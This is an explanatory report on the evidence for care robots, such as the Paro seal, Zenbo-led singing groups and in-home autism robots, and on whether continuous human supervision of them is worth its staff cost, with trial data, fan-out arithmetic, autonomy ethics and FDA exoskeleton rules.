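Paro, a robotic seal, is 57 centimetres long and weighs 2.55 kilograms. It has sensors for touch, sound and posture, and it responds by moving its head and flippers, blinking and making seal noises, but it cannot crawl. It can learn a name, and its software treats stroking as a reward and hitting as a punishment. A Japanese government research institute developed it, and it costs about £5,000, according to *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*.

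For *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility* (2016), Birks, Bodak and colleagues studied what a facilitator does with Paro, a robotic seal. They asked three recreational therapists at a 127-bed care home in regional Australia to keep journals, and interviewed them after about four months. The home had two Paros, and the therapists used them in 30- to 40-minute sessions with one resident or a group.

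The therapists chose whom to visit, put Paro, the robot seal, in residents' arms or on their bed tables, and encouraged them to stroke and talk to it. When a resident was wary, the therapist came back another day, and some then came forward to touch it. Other residents dismissed it at once, and the therapists left them alone. One therapist got a group of residents to write new words about Paro to an old tune, and they laughed and elbowed each other. A dying woman used the robot to tell a therapist how she felt. Paro gave these people something to talk about, but a therapist started the conversation or was there to listen.

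It is hard to separate the robot's effect from the facilitator's. One therapist heard a resident shouting for help. He stopped when he saw her with George, the robot seal, spent the session touching it, and had not started shouting again 20 minutes after she left. The seal may have calmed him, but so may having a visitor come when he called. The only witnesses in the study were the therapists, who felt responsible for making the robots a success.

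### Left alone with the seal

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, removed the facilitator to find out what Paro does by itself. Their trial ran in Queensland from June 2014 to May 2015, with 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. It was cluster-randomised, meaning the researchers randomly assigned whole homes rather than individual residents to the different treatments. This stops residents in the comparison group from playing with another resident's robot.

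In nine homes, 138 residents had Paro for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. A research assistant handed over the robot with the same short script each time, left, and came back at the end to collect it. In ten other homes, 140 residents had the same sessions with a Paro whose robotic features the researchers had disabled, leaving it as a plush toy. The remaining 137 residents had their usual care.

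The residents were willing to be left with Paro. Those in the Paro group received an average of 25.8 of the 30 planned sessions, slightly more than those with the toy. The researchers filmed some sessions and measured how long each person looked at the robot or toy, talked to it, or showed signs of pleasure, agitation and other feelings.

| Comparison after ten weeks | Result | Difference in standard deviations |
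|---|---|---|
| Paro or toy: looking at it | More with Paro | 0.61 |
| Paro or toy: talking to it | More with Paro | 0.29 |
| Paro or toy: pleasure, agitation | No significant difference | |
| Paro or usual care: pleasure | More with Paro | 0.20 |
| Paro or usual care: agitation on video | Less with Paro | 0.12 |
| Paro or usual care: agitation rated by staff | No significant difference | |

Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as a small effect and 0.6 as a medium one. By that scale, the robot held residents' attention well without anyone leading the session, but did little for their mood or agitation. The improvement in agitation was below 0.2, and care staff did not notice it when they rated the residents' behaviour over the previous two weeks.

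The trial found no significant difference in pleasure or agitation between the working Paro and the toy, which had no sensors or software. This suggests that part of any benefit from Paro comes from holding something soft, or from a pleasant assistant visiting three times a week. The result doesn't show that the two are equally effective, though, because the toy did not outperform usual care on either measure.

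Some residents may also have disliked the robot. In the first and fifth weeks, people with Paro showed more anger than people in usual care, and in the fifth week they also showed more than people with the toy. These differences were small, and in a table with dozens of comparisons a few would reach significance by chance. By the tenth week, neither difference was significant. Still, a facilitator could have taken Paro away from a resident it annoyed. In this trial, the resident might have had to wait for the assistant to return.

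The residents may also have been less alone than the word "nonfacilitated" suggests. On the days that produced the video results, the research assistants who brought the robot also filmed, using a small handheld camera and trying to be unobtrusive. They did not encourage anyone to play, but a person with dementia may behave differently when a familiar visitor is nearby.

### Sessions that nurses led

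In the best-known trial with a facilitator, held in Norwegian nursing homes, nurses trained by the researchers led groups of residents in half-hour sessions with the robot Paro, twice a week for 12 weeks (Jøranson and colleagues, 2015, *Effects on Symptoms of Agitation and Depression in Persons with Dementia*). The trial compared 27 residents with Paro to 26 without, and the Paro group became less agitated and less depressed, according to *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a review of 13 randomised trials by Lu, Lan and colleagues (2021).

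The groups did not differ significantly when the sessions ended. Three months later, they differed by 5.5 points on a staff-rated agitation scale (p = 0.048). Residents in the Paro group had improved, while the others had got worse. It would be strange for a nurse's encouragement or a robot's company to have most of its effect after the sessions had ended. With so few people, chance worsening in the comparison group could explain much of the difference.

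The two trials differed in almost everything, including whether a nurse led the session, so comparing them doesn't show that Paro works when a nurse leads and barely works when nobody does.

| | Moyle and colleagues | Jøranson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who was there | One resident, mostly alone | A group of residents and a trained nurse |
| Sessions | 15 minutes, three times a week | 30 minutes, twice a week |
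| Length | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Most time anyone could have with Paro | 7.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Residents compared | 415 | 53 |
| Compared with | Toy, and usual care | Usual care |

If the Norwegian residents really did better, the reason might be having a nurse present, being with other residents, or having up to 60% more time with the robot. Their comparison group had no sessions, so the same nurse might have achieved as much with a plush toy or a songbook. With only two trials, statistical adjustment can't separate the effects of the nurse, the group and the longer sessions, because they always occurred together.

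Pooled results don't show what a session leader adds either, because each average mixes sessions that had a leader with sessions that had none. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a systematic review, pooled these two trials and found that Paro reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.61). It found no effect on depression across four trials. The June 2026 meta-analysis *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* found the same 0.32 benefit for agitation across four trials with 484 people, but its interval of −0.07 to 0.71 does not rule out zero benefit.

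Lu and colleagues found that the results of three Paro trials, including Moyle's and Jøranson's, varied no more than chance would produce. If a facilitator made an enormous difference, the results should have varied more. But with only three trials, this test could detect only a very large difference.

An earlier pilot by Moyle's team gives a better idea of what the robot adds, because both groups had an organised activity. In 2013 the team compared Paro with a reading group, in 45-minute sessions on three afternoons a week for five weeks. Lu and colleagues list nine people in each group, and report more pleasure and a better quality of life with Paro, but also more wandering. The results suggest that Paro is better than reading, but the pilot included only 18 people and didn't test Paro without someone leading the sessions.

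### Who might need the help

The effect of a facilitator may depend on how severe the dementia is. In *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia*, Bradley, Shanker and colleagues (2023) describe a second analysis of the Queensland residents who had Paro. Residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more from Paro, and the analysis included a recommendation to limit its use to people with low to moderate agitation.

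The Norwegian results suggest the opposite. In a later report on the nurse-led groups, which Bradley and colleagues also describe, residents with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication than the comparison group. The therapists Birks and colleagues interviewed also saw residents with dementia, including some at an advanced stage, respond more than residents with sharper minds, who tended to dismiss the seal.

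A facilitator could explain the contrast. Someone with mild dementia can work out what to do with a robotic seal, but someone with severe dementia may need another person to guide her hand to the fur and talk to her about it. Facilitation would then be most valuable for the people least able to object to a robot they dislike. Neither trial was designed to test this explanation. The Queensland analysis measured engagement and mood, and the Norwegian one measured quality of life and medication. Therapists who encourage a resident are also bound to remember the times it worked.

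Direct comparisons are rare. Trainum and colleagues found five studies that compared sessions with more and less staff involvement. Three had better results with more involvement, and two with less. One of those two brought older people together with preschool children, who may not have needed an adult to get things started. In *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues (2023) also had the impression that Paro did better in groups or with a facilitator, but they inferred this largely from separate trials, which has the difficulties already described.

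### Six group homes in Japan

The newest trial of Paro tested how much the robot could help older adults with dementia if staff did little more than bring it into the room. For *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) worked with six group homes in Tokyo and Hyogo. Group homes are small residences where people with dementia live together with some independence and staff on hand.

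The researchers randomly assigned each home to hour-long sessions with Paro, either once or three times a week, for one month. A staff member put the robot on the central table of the day room between lunch and the afternoon snack, announced "PARO is here", and invited the residents to play with it. Four or five participants shared each robot. Staff could help someone reach it, and the researchers asked them to step in if one resident kept it to herself. Otherwise, staff were not to encourage anyone or join in. At the end of the session, they announced that it was time to put Paro away.

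The results come from a questionnaire on 12 symptoms of dementia, such as agitation, apathy and disturbed sleep. A senior care worker in each home rated each symptom's severity from 1 to 3 and its burden on staff from 0 to 5. Total scores can reach 36 for severity and 60 for burden, and lower scores are better.

| Average score | Once a week (53 residents) | Three times a week (32 residents) |
|---|---|---|
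| Severity before | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Severity after | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Burden before | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| Burden after | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Burden fell by about half in the homes that had Paro three times a week and rose slightly in the others. After the researchers adjusted for the grouping of residents within homes, the difference between the two changes was −3.29 points (95% CI −6.26 to −0.32, p = 0.030). The difference in severity was −1.98 points (95% CI −4.10 to 0.15, p = 0.068), which was not statistically significant. Nobody reported any harm.

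Inoue and colleagues call the severity result clinically meaningful and think a larger trial would have confirmed it. They may be right, but the interval also includes no effect. They stopped the trial in March 2020 because of COVID-19, with 85 participants to analyse instead of the planned 147, which reduced the chance of detecting the effect they had expected from 80% to 59%. The report appeared in February 2026, almost six years later, so the evidence is older than the publication date suggests.

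A more serious limitation is that every group had Paro. The researchers thought earlier studies had already shown that the robot was effective, so they compared only two amounts of time with it. The trial therefore shows the effect of three hours a week only if one hour has no effect. Otherwise, it shows only the difference between a small dose and a larger one. No home had a facilitator either, so the trial can't show whether one would have helped. Staff in homes with more unled sessions did report less burden.

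Residents in the once-a-week homes also began with severity scores about three points higher than the others, a bigger gap than the effect the researchers were looking for. This imbalance doesn't obviously explain the result, because groups that start unusually far apart tend to move closer together by chance, and these moved further apart. But with only six homes to allocate, one well-run home could have affected its whole group's result. Better staffing, for example, might lead to both milder symptoms at the start and a bigger improvement during the month. Adjusting for age, sex and level of care gave similar findings but could not account for how each home was run.

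The questionnaire scores may also be biased. The occupational therapists who oversaw the assessments did not know which homes had more sessions, but the care workers who gave the scores must have known, because the robot was on their day-room table. A care worker who likes Paro, or looks forward to a quieter hour after lunch, could easily circle a lower number for burden. Staff may also have felt less burdened because the residents were occupied, even if the residents' symptoms had not changed. That could be a real benefit, and it would fit the clear result for burden and the doubtful one for severity.

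Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, co-authored the paper and is the technical director of a company that the paper names as a competing interest. According to the paper, he took no part in choosing the homes or in collecting or analysing the data.

The researchers could not tell how much each resident used Paro, the robot seal, because cameras were not allowed in the homes and they had to rely on audio recordings. They also counted people who sat and enjoyed watching as well as those who held Paro. In a group of five, one resident might have had Paro for 50 minutes while the rest looked on.

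Even this minimal arrangement needed staff. Beforehand, they judged whether each resident disliked animals or soft toys, watched how residents reacted to Paro, and left out anyone who showed an aversion. On the day, they checked that each person was well and willing, carried the robot in, helped people reach it, made sure everyone had a turn, and took it away. Most of this takes a few minutes at the beginning and end of the hour. Making sure that people share takes longer, because someone has to be within sight or hearing of the table to notice if a resident has taken over the robot. By the definitions used here, this was minimally supervised use, so calling it unsupervised would overstate what the trial shows.

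The difference is still large for a short-staffed home. One care worker can clear up after lunch while occasionally checking on a table of residents with a robotic seal, but she could not clear up while leading a singalong.

### A robot in charge of the group

Paro trials mostly test whether a robot needs a human leader. Some developers plan to go further and have the robot lead the group without a therapist present. Among 69 studies, Trainum and colleagues found only one that compared a robot-led activity with a similar one led by a person, and the person-led activity had better results.

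That study is Liao, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Can occupational therapy manpower be replaced with social robots*. It ran at a care centre in New Taipei City between May and July 2020, when keeping therapists and residents apart had become a way to prevent infection. Fourteen volunteers aged 65 or over joined one of two singing groups of seven. An occupational therapist led one group, and Zenbo, a small social robot that plays songs and videos, led the other. Each group met once a week for eight weeks and sang for about 40 minutes each time.

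After the fourth and eighth sessions, the participants filled in a questionnaire on 12 "therapeutic factors", which psychologists use to describe what people gain from group therapy. The factors include group cohesiveness, hope, learning from other members, and catharsis (the release of feelings). Scores run from 2 to 10.

At week four, the therapist's group scored higher on all 12 factors, and the difference was significant for eight. By week eight, the difference remained significant for only three: passing on information, catharsis, and imitating others.

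| Average score | Robot, week 4 | Therapist, week 4 | Robot, week 8 | Therapist, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group cohesiveness | 7.9 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Learning from other members | 4.3 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Hope | 5.7 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Passing on information | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Imitating others | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The gap closed as people in the robot's group came to feel that they were learning more from one another and the therapist's group lost some of its early enthusiasm. The change in the robot's group may have come from getting used to Zenbo, or from having to organise itself without a human leader. The therapist kept a clear lead in explaining things and giving people something to copy, which a robot that plays songs would not be expected to match.

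Seven people in each group is too few for firm conclusions. The researchers don't describe assigning volunteers to groups at random, so one group may have had friendlier people or better singers. The published results are also inconsistent in places. For instance, the text says that learning from other members changed significantly in the therapist's group, but the table gives that result for a different factor. None of the participants had dementia, so the study is a poor guide to the residents who most often use Paro.

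Trainum and colleagues summarise Liao and colleagues' result as significantly greater therapeutic effects with a therapist. This is fair for week four but too simple for week eight. Liao and colleagues conclude that robots might take over parts of a group activity but can't replace the therapist's sessions.

A robot that leads badly might still be worth having where there would otherwise be no singing group. The study does not show that somebody must supervise the robot, because the therapist did not watch over Zenbo or correct it. She ran a different group without a robot, and the participants got more from her for at least the first few weeks. That result supports hiring another therapist to lead singing rather than to supervise the robot.

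### Autism robots at home

DREAM's trials always had a therapist or another adult with the child, so they did not show what happens when a robot for autistic children goes home with the family. In *Improving Social Skills in Children with ASD Using a Long-Term, In-Home Social Robot*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) put a robot in the homes of 12 autistic children aged six to 12 for a month and asked for a 30-minute session every day.

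The robot worked by itself, running activities in which the child followed a story about emotions, worked out what somebody else could see or know, or put events in order. It adjusted the difficulty based on how the child had done before. It also demonstrated social behaviour, such as looking at the person who was speaking. By the end of the month, the children were better at joint attention with an adult without the robot there, and parents and other carers reported that the children communicated more and needed less prompting.

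No therapist was present, but the researchers designed every session for a carer to join the child and the robot in the activities. In this report's terms, the robot led the session and the carer shared the facilitator's job, because the child practised with her. This was sensible because the sessions were meant to help the child get on with people.

It also makes the result difficult to interpret. In a family that kept to the schedule, an adult and child spent about 15 hours in a month doing social-skills exercises together, giving each other their full attention. That might improve joint attention with any decent set of games. The study had no comparison group that did the same activities on a tablet or in a book, and no group in which the child used the robot while the parent did something else. The study does show that a family can run a month of sessions without a professional in the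 house, and that the children stayed interested.

Later work made the robot better at adapting. Clabaugh and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, left a fully autonomous robot for about a month with 17 children aged three to seven. It adjusted the difficulty of each task and the amount of help it gave based on how the child had done so far. All the children improved at the skills it taught, and their families found it useful. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot and how much from a month of practice.

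A parent or therapist who facilitates also has to notice when a child has lost interest and regain her attention. Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions*, used recordings of home sessions to train software to recognise when a child was engaged. The software scored about 0.9 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They analysed the recordings after the sessions had finished, so they showed that a robot could probably tell when a child had lost interest, but not that it could regain her attention as well as a parent or therapist could.

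None of these home studies compared children whose parents joined in with children who used the robot alone. A trial like the one suggested for stroke patients could do so, with the parent taking part in half of the families and staying within earshot in the other half. Measuring how the parents coped would also be worthwhile, because half an hour a day is a lot for a family that already has to fit in appointments, school and other children.

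## How can constant supervision cancel the benefit?

Supervision takes up somebody's time, and being watched can change how a patient behaves. Requiring it throughout every session could therefore take away some of a care robot's benefits, such as extra practice or the chance to eat lunch alone.

### One supervisor, one robot

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can manage at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she must then spend with the robot to bring it back to its best. The formula is:

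fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In an invented example, stroke patients are training on hand robots, and each can work alone for 12 minutes (the neglect time) before needing three minutes of a therapist's help. While one patient works alone, the therapist has time to help four others, so she can look after five. If she has to watch a patient continuously, the neglect time is zero and she can look after only one.

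| Time each patient can carry on alone | Calculation | Patients per therapist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 ÷ 3 + 1 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 3 ÷ 3 + 1 | 2 |
| 12 minutes | 12 ÷ 3 + 1 | 5 |
| 27 minutes | 27 ÷ 3 + 1 | 10 |

A rule of constant supervision would put every robot in the top row, however well it worked, and would waste the most staff time on the robots that least need watching. If engineers improved the hand robot until patients needed help only every 27 minutes, a clinic following the rule would save no staff time. The rule would waste little staff time on an untethered exoskeleton, because the wearer might fall at any second, so the neglect time is already close to zero.

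The formula is only a rough guide to care. Crandall and colleagues developed it for mobile robots and treat the result as an upper limit for identical robots that don't affect one another's work. The therapist with five patients would be busy every minute of the session. Neglect time is also an average, so some patients will need her after two minutes, and if two need her at once, one has to wait. Waiting is safe for a patient whose robot has locked its handles but not for someone choking on food from a feeding robot, so a care home would have to plan around the longest safe wait.

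Staff may also return to a robot sooner than they need to. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* notes that users who don't trust a robot intervene much earlier. *Fan-Out Revisited*, by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. It found that the older formulas overestimated how many robots people managed. In the example, a nervous therapist who went back to each patient after three minutes and stayed for three could look after only two patients.

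*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulations and reached the opposite conclusion. The largest workable team was never smaller than the fan-out estimate. The results may differ because the simulations did not capture how nervous real supervisors get.

### What four hours of staff time can buy

Staff time matters in a care home even when the robot is nearly harmless. For example, a home with 40 residents might divide them into eight groups of five and give each group three one-hour sessions a week with a companion robot such as Paro, for a total of 24 sessions. A care worker can either stay for the whole hour or spend ten minutes setting up the session and collecting the robot afterwards.

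| | Care worker stays | Care worker sets up and collects |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per session | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Staff time for 24 sessions | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| Sessions possible with 4 staff hours | 4 | 24 |
| Average time with the robot per resident | 30 minutes a week | 3 hours a week |

If the home can spare only four hours a week, constant supervision leaves half the groups without a session. Supervision is the better use of those hours only if a supervised session is worth more than six times as much as an unsupervised one. A session's worth is its benefit to the residents minus its expected harm, which is the chance of an injury multiplied by its severity.

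Suppose an unsupervised session gives a group one point of benefit, and a supervised one gives one and a half because the care worker draws in the quieter residents. Each week, the home could then get six points from four supervised sessions, or 24 points from 24 unsupervised ones before counting injuries. Assume also that a supervisor would prevent every injury. If an injury did as much harm as 100 unsupervised sessions did good, supervision would be better overall only if residents in unsupervised sessions had an injury at least every five or six weeks or so. If the injury were a broken hip that outweighed 10,000 sessions, one about every 11 years would be enough.

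A soft tabletop robot like Paro is unlikely to break anyone's hip even once in 11 years, but a robot that helps residents out of their chairs might do so much more often. By the same arithmetic, it can therefore make sense to leave Paro alone with residents but keep a carer beside the lifting robot.

The factor of six depends on generous assumptions. In the Japanese group homes, staff also had to notice if one resident kept Paro to herself. If occasional checks added five minutes to each session, the home could run 16 sessions in its four hours, and the factor would fall to four. Extra sessions may also do less good than the first. If a group's second session in a week did half as much good as its first, and the third a quarter as much, the 24 sessions would do as much good as 14 first sessions. A supervised session would then need to do more than three and a half times as much good as a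 first unsupervised one.

In some homes, unsupervised use would have no advantage. A care worker who has to sit in the day room anyway can watch the robot at little extra cost. If residents with severe dementia ignore the robot unless someone guides their hands to it, 24 unsupervised sessions may not help them, and four supervised ones would be better. A richer home could pay for the other 20 hours of supervision, about half a full-time job.

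Stroke clinics face a similar choice, though practice there is usually one-to-one. For the average patient in the Swiss trial, constant supervision would have meant either less practice or six more hours of a therapist's time.

### Do care robots save staff time?

The calculation shows how much staff time a home could save, but a real home might save much less. Supporters of care robots often claim that robots improve users' wellbeing and autonomy and also ease staff shortages. Ethicists call this the double-benefit argument.

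Haltaufderheide and colleagues set out the argument that ageing populations will need more care than the available staff can provide, and that robots can meet some of that need with fewer resources and without reducing anyone's wellbeing or autonomy. They looked for evidence of these benefits in 39 reports of comparative studies, published up to 2021 and covering 1,791 participants.

Ten of those reports referred to the whole argument, but the reviewers found no evidence that robots had reduced care staff's work or that staff had used freed time for other care. The only study of Paro's value for money found that both Paro and a plush toy might be more cost-effective than usual care, but that the toy was far better value. In a trial of iRobi, a robot for people recovering at home after hospital treatment for chronic lung disease, people with the robot kept to their medication and therapy better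 than the control group, and there was a net saving.

So few studies in the review measured efficiency that it could have missed real time savings. Haltaufderheide and colleagues suspect, however, that robots mostly change what staff do, turning care workers into mediators, supervisors and controllers of the technology. A rule of constant supervision would guarantee this, because every hour with a robot would take an hour of staff time. But if robots save hardly any time even without the rule, staff have less to lose from it.

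A newer Dutch study gives the efficiency claim some support. Robot Maatje, a social robot, reminds autistic adults to do things like brush their teeth, take medication or write a shopping list. IO+'s *Deploying a care robot gives staff more room for guidance* (2026) summarises three years of research on it by Ellen Janssen of Fontys university, with an autism centre in Helmond. Carers told her the robot took over routine reminders and left them more time for intensive guidance and emotional support. She also reports the clients' quality of life clearly improved.

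Carers first had the extra work of introducing the robot to each client and programming it with suitable tasks and wording. Some clients found it childish or disliked its camera. IO+ gives no figure for the hours saved, and Janssen collected her evidence through questionnaires, meetings and interviews, so the study mainly shows that carers felt they had more time. The data that Haltaufderheide and colleagues reviewed did not include such impressions.

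Janssen describes the robot as an extension of the carers, available around the clock. Under constant supervision, it would be available only when a carer was. A carer who had to stand by while the robot reminded a client to brush his teeth could just as easily remind him herself.

### Independence

Some of Robot Maatje's clients want to manage their day with less help, and a carer in the room would get in the way of that even if she had time to spare. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) argue that such independence is often worth a small risk. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a household robot called Care-O-bot for frail and isolated older people. They think a care robot should promote autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness, and that autonomy should normally come first when these conflict.

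The argument begins with how society treats younger adults. A forgetful 40-year-old is allowed to run his own life, make mistakes and live with the consequences. An older person who is forgetful or unsteady is no less an adult, so anyone who wants to restrict her has to show that she is less able to make decisions. Neither age alone nor trouble walking shows this.

Sorell and Draper also point out that most risks are not risks of disaster. An older woman might rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walking frame, and they would let her get up and switch off the robot's prompts to use the frame. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want a high threshold for interfering because an overly cautious regime could leave her with few decisions of her own.

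Privacy also supports autonomy, because people who are alone can find out what they can still do. A man unsure whether he can carry a cup of tea across the kitchen might try it when nobody is there, but not in front of a daughter who would take the cup from him. Sorell and Draper therefore prefer technology that alerts the user before anyone else. A user who has missed her tablets can then decide whether to take them, and one who has fallen but thinks she can cope can decide that it is not an emergency.

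They make exceptions for serious danger. A robot should stop what it is doing if the user's vital signs suddenly change. It should also refuse to drop her from a balcony, even if she asks it to, because it could not tell whether she had decided freely and competently.

They also distinguish autonomy, which is choosing for oneself, from independence, which is being able to act on a choice without other people's permission or help. Constant supervision mainly threatens independence. Under the rule, a woman could still choose to use a feeding robot, but she could eat lunch only when a carer was free to supervise.

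Relatives have interests too, since they often deal with the consequences of an accident. Draper later explored these ideas with Simon Jenkins. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) reports on 21 focus groups in which 123 older people and carers in Britain, France and the Netherlands discussed four fictional robot users. One of them, Louis, is 75, falls regularly and won't let his robot tell his family. After one fall he couldn't get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to provide extra care.

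Some participants thought relatives who did so much for Louis could expect something in return. Jenkins and Draper agree that an older person's interests should sometimes give way to those of carers. In Louis's case, though, an automatic alert would spare him hours on the floor without putting anyone in his home all day. The participants were also judging invented cases, and many belonged to panels the robot project had already set up, so their views may not be typical.

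### People who cannot weigh the risk

The argument for autonomy is weakest for people with dementia. Sorell and Draper limit it to people with capacity, meaning those who can understand a decision well enough to make it. A woman who doesn't realise she could fall has not chosen to risk a bruise. She also can't learn her limits from falls she doesn't remember.

Supervision might protect her independence in the long run, because a broken hip could mean leaving home for good. Jenkins and Draper conclude more generally that carers may sometimes limit an older person's autonomy for a while to protect it later.

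This is a strong objection to leaving her alone with a robot that could injure her, but not with one that only plays music or reminds her to drink. Dementia doesn't take away all of a person's preferences at once. Someone who can't judge whether an exoskeleton is safe may still show clearly that she hates having a stranger in her bedroom. If the supervisor distresses her, that distress is a harm to weigh against the injuries the supervisor might prevent.

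A person in the early stages of dementia could say in advance how much supervision she would accept. Sorell and Draper suggest something similar for robots that push people to do rehabilitation exercises, with the user agreeing to the terms when the robot arrives. Her stated wishes could guide her carers later, but they would need to reconsider them if she became frightened of a robot she had once liked.

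### Honesty when nobody is listening

People may also be less honest when they think someone is listening. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults for a health interview with a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen who asked about matters such as sleep. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence was running the interview, and others that a person in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what the character said. Separately, they varied who was really in control, so some people who thought they were talking to software had a human operator.

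| Average score | Believed a computer was in control | Believed a person was in control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | 0.03 |
| Trying to make a good impression | 56.3 | 59.8 | 0.05 |

The scores depended on whether participants believed that someone was listening, while whether a human was really operating the character made no significant difference to either score. One participant who thought there were people in the other room said afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

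These scores measure how participants felt about the interview, not how much they revealed. Health Exec's *Patients share more with virtual docs* adds that people who believed they were talking to a computer also showed more intense sadness, and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose. But the differences were modest, and the researchers excluded more than a third of the people they recruited, including everyone who answered wrongly when asked who controlled the character. People who readily believe in a computer interviewer may also be more comfortable confiding in one.

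Neither group had another person in the room, so the experiment is more relevant to remote supervision than to a therapist sitting beside the patient. It suggests that a therapist watching live from another building could still make a patient hold back. A single conversation with a character on a screen is also very different from months with a care robot. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people became more concerned with giving socially acceptable answers the longer they talked to a virtual human, so any gain in honesty might fade.

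The same research group later tried the method with American soldiers, who often hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress for fear of harming their careers. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) recruited 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan, and analysed results for 24. The soldiers answered three questions about symptoms on an official form that went into their military records, and answered the same questions again on an anonymised version. A virtual human then asked similar questions during a longer conversation.

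The soldiers reported more symptoms to the virtual human than on either form. A second, larger sample of soldiers and veterans showed a similar effect, but it only approached statistical significance. Lucas and colleagues think both the privacy and the virtual human's sympathetic manner helped, since the anonymised form was private too. But in the first study the virtual human always came after the anonymised form and worded the questions slightly differently, so the soldiers may simply have become more willing to answer. Neither study compared an automated interviewer with one under live human supervision, but Lucas and colleagues cite 2016 work by Pickard and others, which found that people were more comfortable disclosing to an automated virtual interviewer than to a human one.

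A stroke patient might tell a robot that she has skipped her exercises, or a man with dementia might tell it that he is frightened of a member of staff. Neither admission does much good unless somebody hears about it. The clinic should therefore tell patients who will read the robot's records, as well as who is watching, even if some patients then say less. If it let a patient think she was confiding only in a machine while a nurse read every word, it would be deceiving her, and she would probably stop confiding once she found out.

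A care robot can intrude on privacy even when no one is supervising it, because it may record more than a visitor would notice. In Eindhoven University of Technology's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*, the philosopher Lambèr Royakkers asks who would want a camera following them when they are undressed or in the bath, and who will make sure the recordings are stored safely.

Older people in the focus groups disagreed about how much a robot should report. Some were happy for it to send health information to a nurse, while others called this "unethical" or "Big Brotherish". A professional carer worried that the robot could be programmed "to turn against me". One participant suggested that the patient and the nurse look at the robot's record together, which would feel less like the robot informing on the patient. They could do this without anyone watching a session live.

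### When the supervisor's company is the benefit

Some residents would welcome a supervisor. A care worker who spends an hour beside a lonely man may do him more good than the robot, and he may not care that her job is to watch the robot. The Paro trials also do not show how much of the robot's effect came from the people who brought it. If her company is the main benefit, he would lose that benefit if she were taken away to save staff time.

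The care home calculation can show this too. Suppose a session with a warm and attentive care worker is worth eight unsupervised ones. Four such sessions are worth 32 points, compared with 24 for the unsupervised sessions, so the home should have her stay. Its residents may disagree. Royakkers observes that one person may treasure a single human contact a day, while another would prefer a robot at the bedside.

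If a manager used the 20 hours saved by unsupervised sessions to cut staff, the residents would have more time with Paro but less with people. Sorell and Draper acknowledge that technology in the home sometimes reduces visits from carers. Where a manager would make such cuts, a rule requiring somebody to attend every session might protect some human contact, even if it did not improve safety.

Constant supervision would be an awkward way to protect residents' time with the care worker, because she could be with them only while the robot was running. If her company is so valuable, the home should also compare the robot sessions with four hours of singing or conversation led by the same care worker, which it could provide without buying a robot.

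## What supervision do laws and standards require?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring a qualified person to watch every care robot. The closest is a US rule for powered exoskeletons, under which a paralysed person who uses one to walk at home is supposed to have a trained companion present. European law mostly deals with design. It requires manufacturers to make certain robots easy to oversee and stop, but does not specify how closely anyone must watch them.

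### The exoskeleton companion

In June 2013, Argo Medical Technologies asked the FDA to classify ReWalk, the exoskeleton that American veterans later tried at home. The FDA agreed a year later and created a new category of medical device for powered exoskeletons.

The FDA's *De Novo Summary (K131798)* sets different conditions for different injuries. Doctors describe a spinal cord injury by the nearest vertebra, counting down through the chest (T) and lower back (L). People with injuries from T7 to L5 could walk in ReWalk "with supervision of a specially trained companion". People with injuries from T4 to T6, who usually have less control of their trunk, could use it only in rehabilitation institutions.

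The FDA's conditions require the companion to complete a training programme and to supervise whenever the user walks. They don't specify how close the companion should stand, but someone in the next room could not prevent a fall. The companion doesn't have to be a clinician, so a husband with no medical background can supervise once he has finished the course. This counts as constant supervision if the course is enough to make him "qualified".

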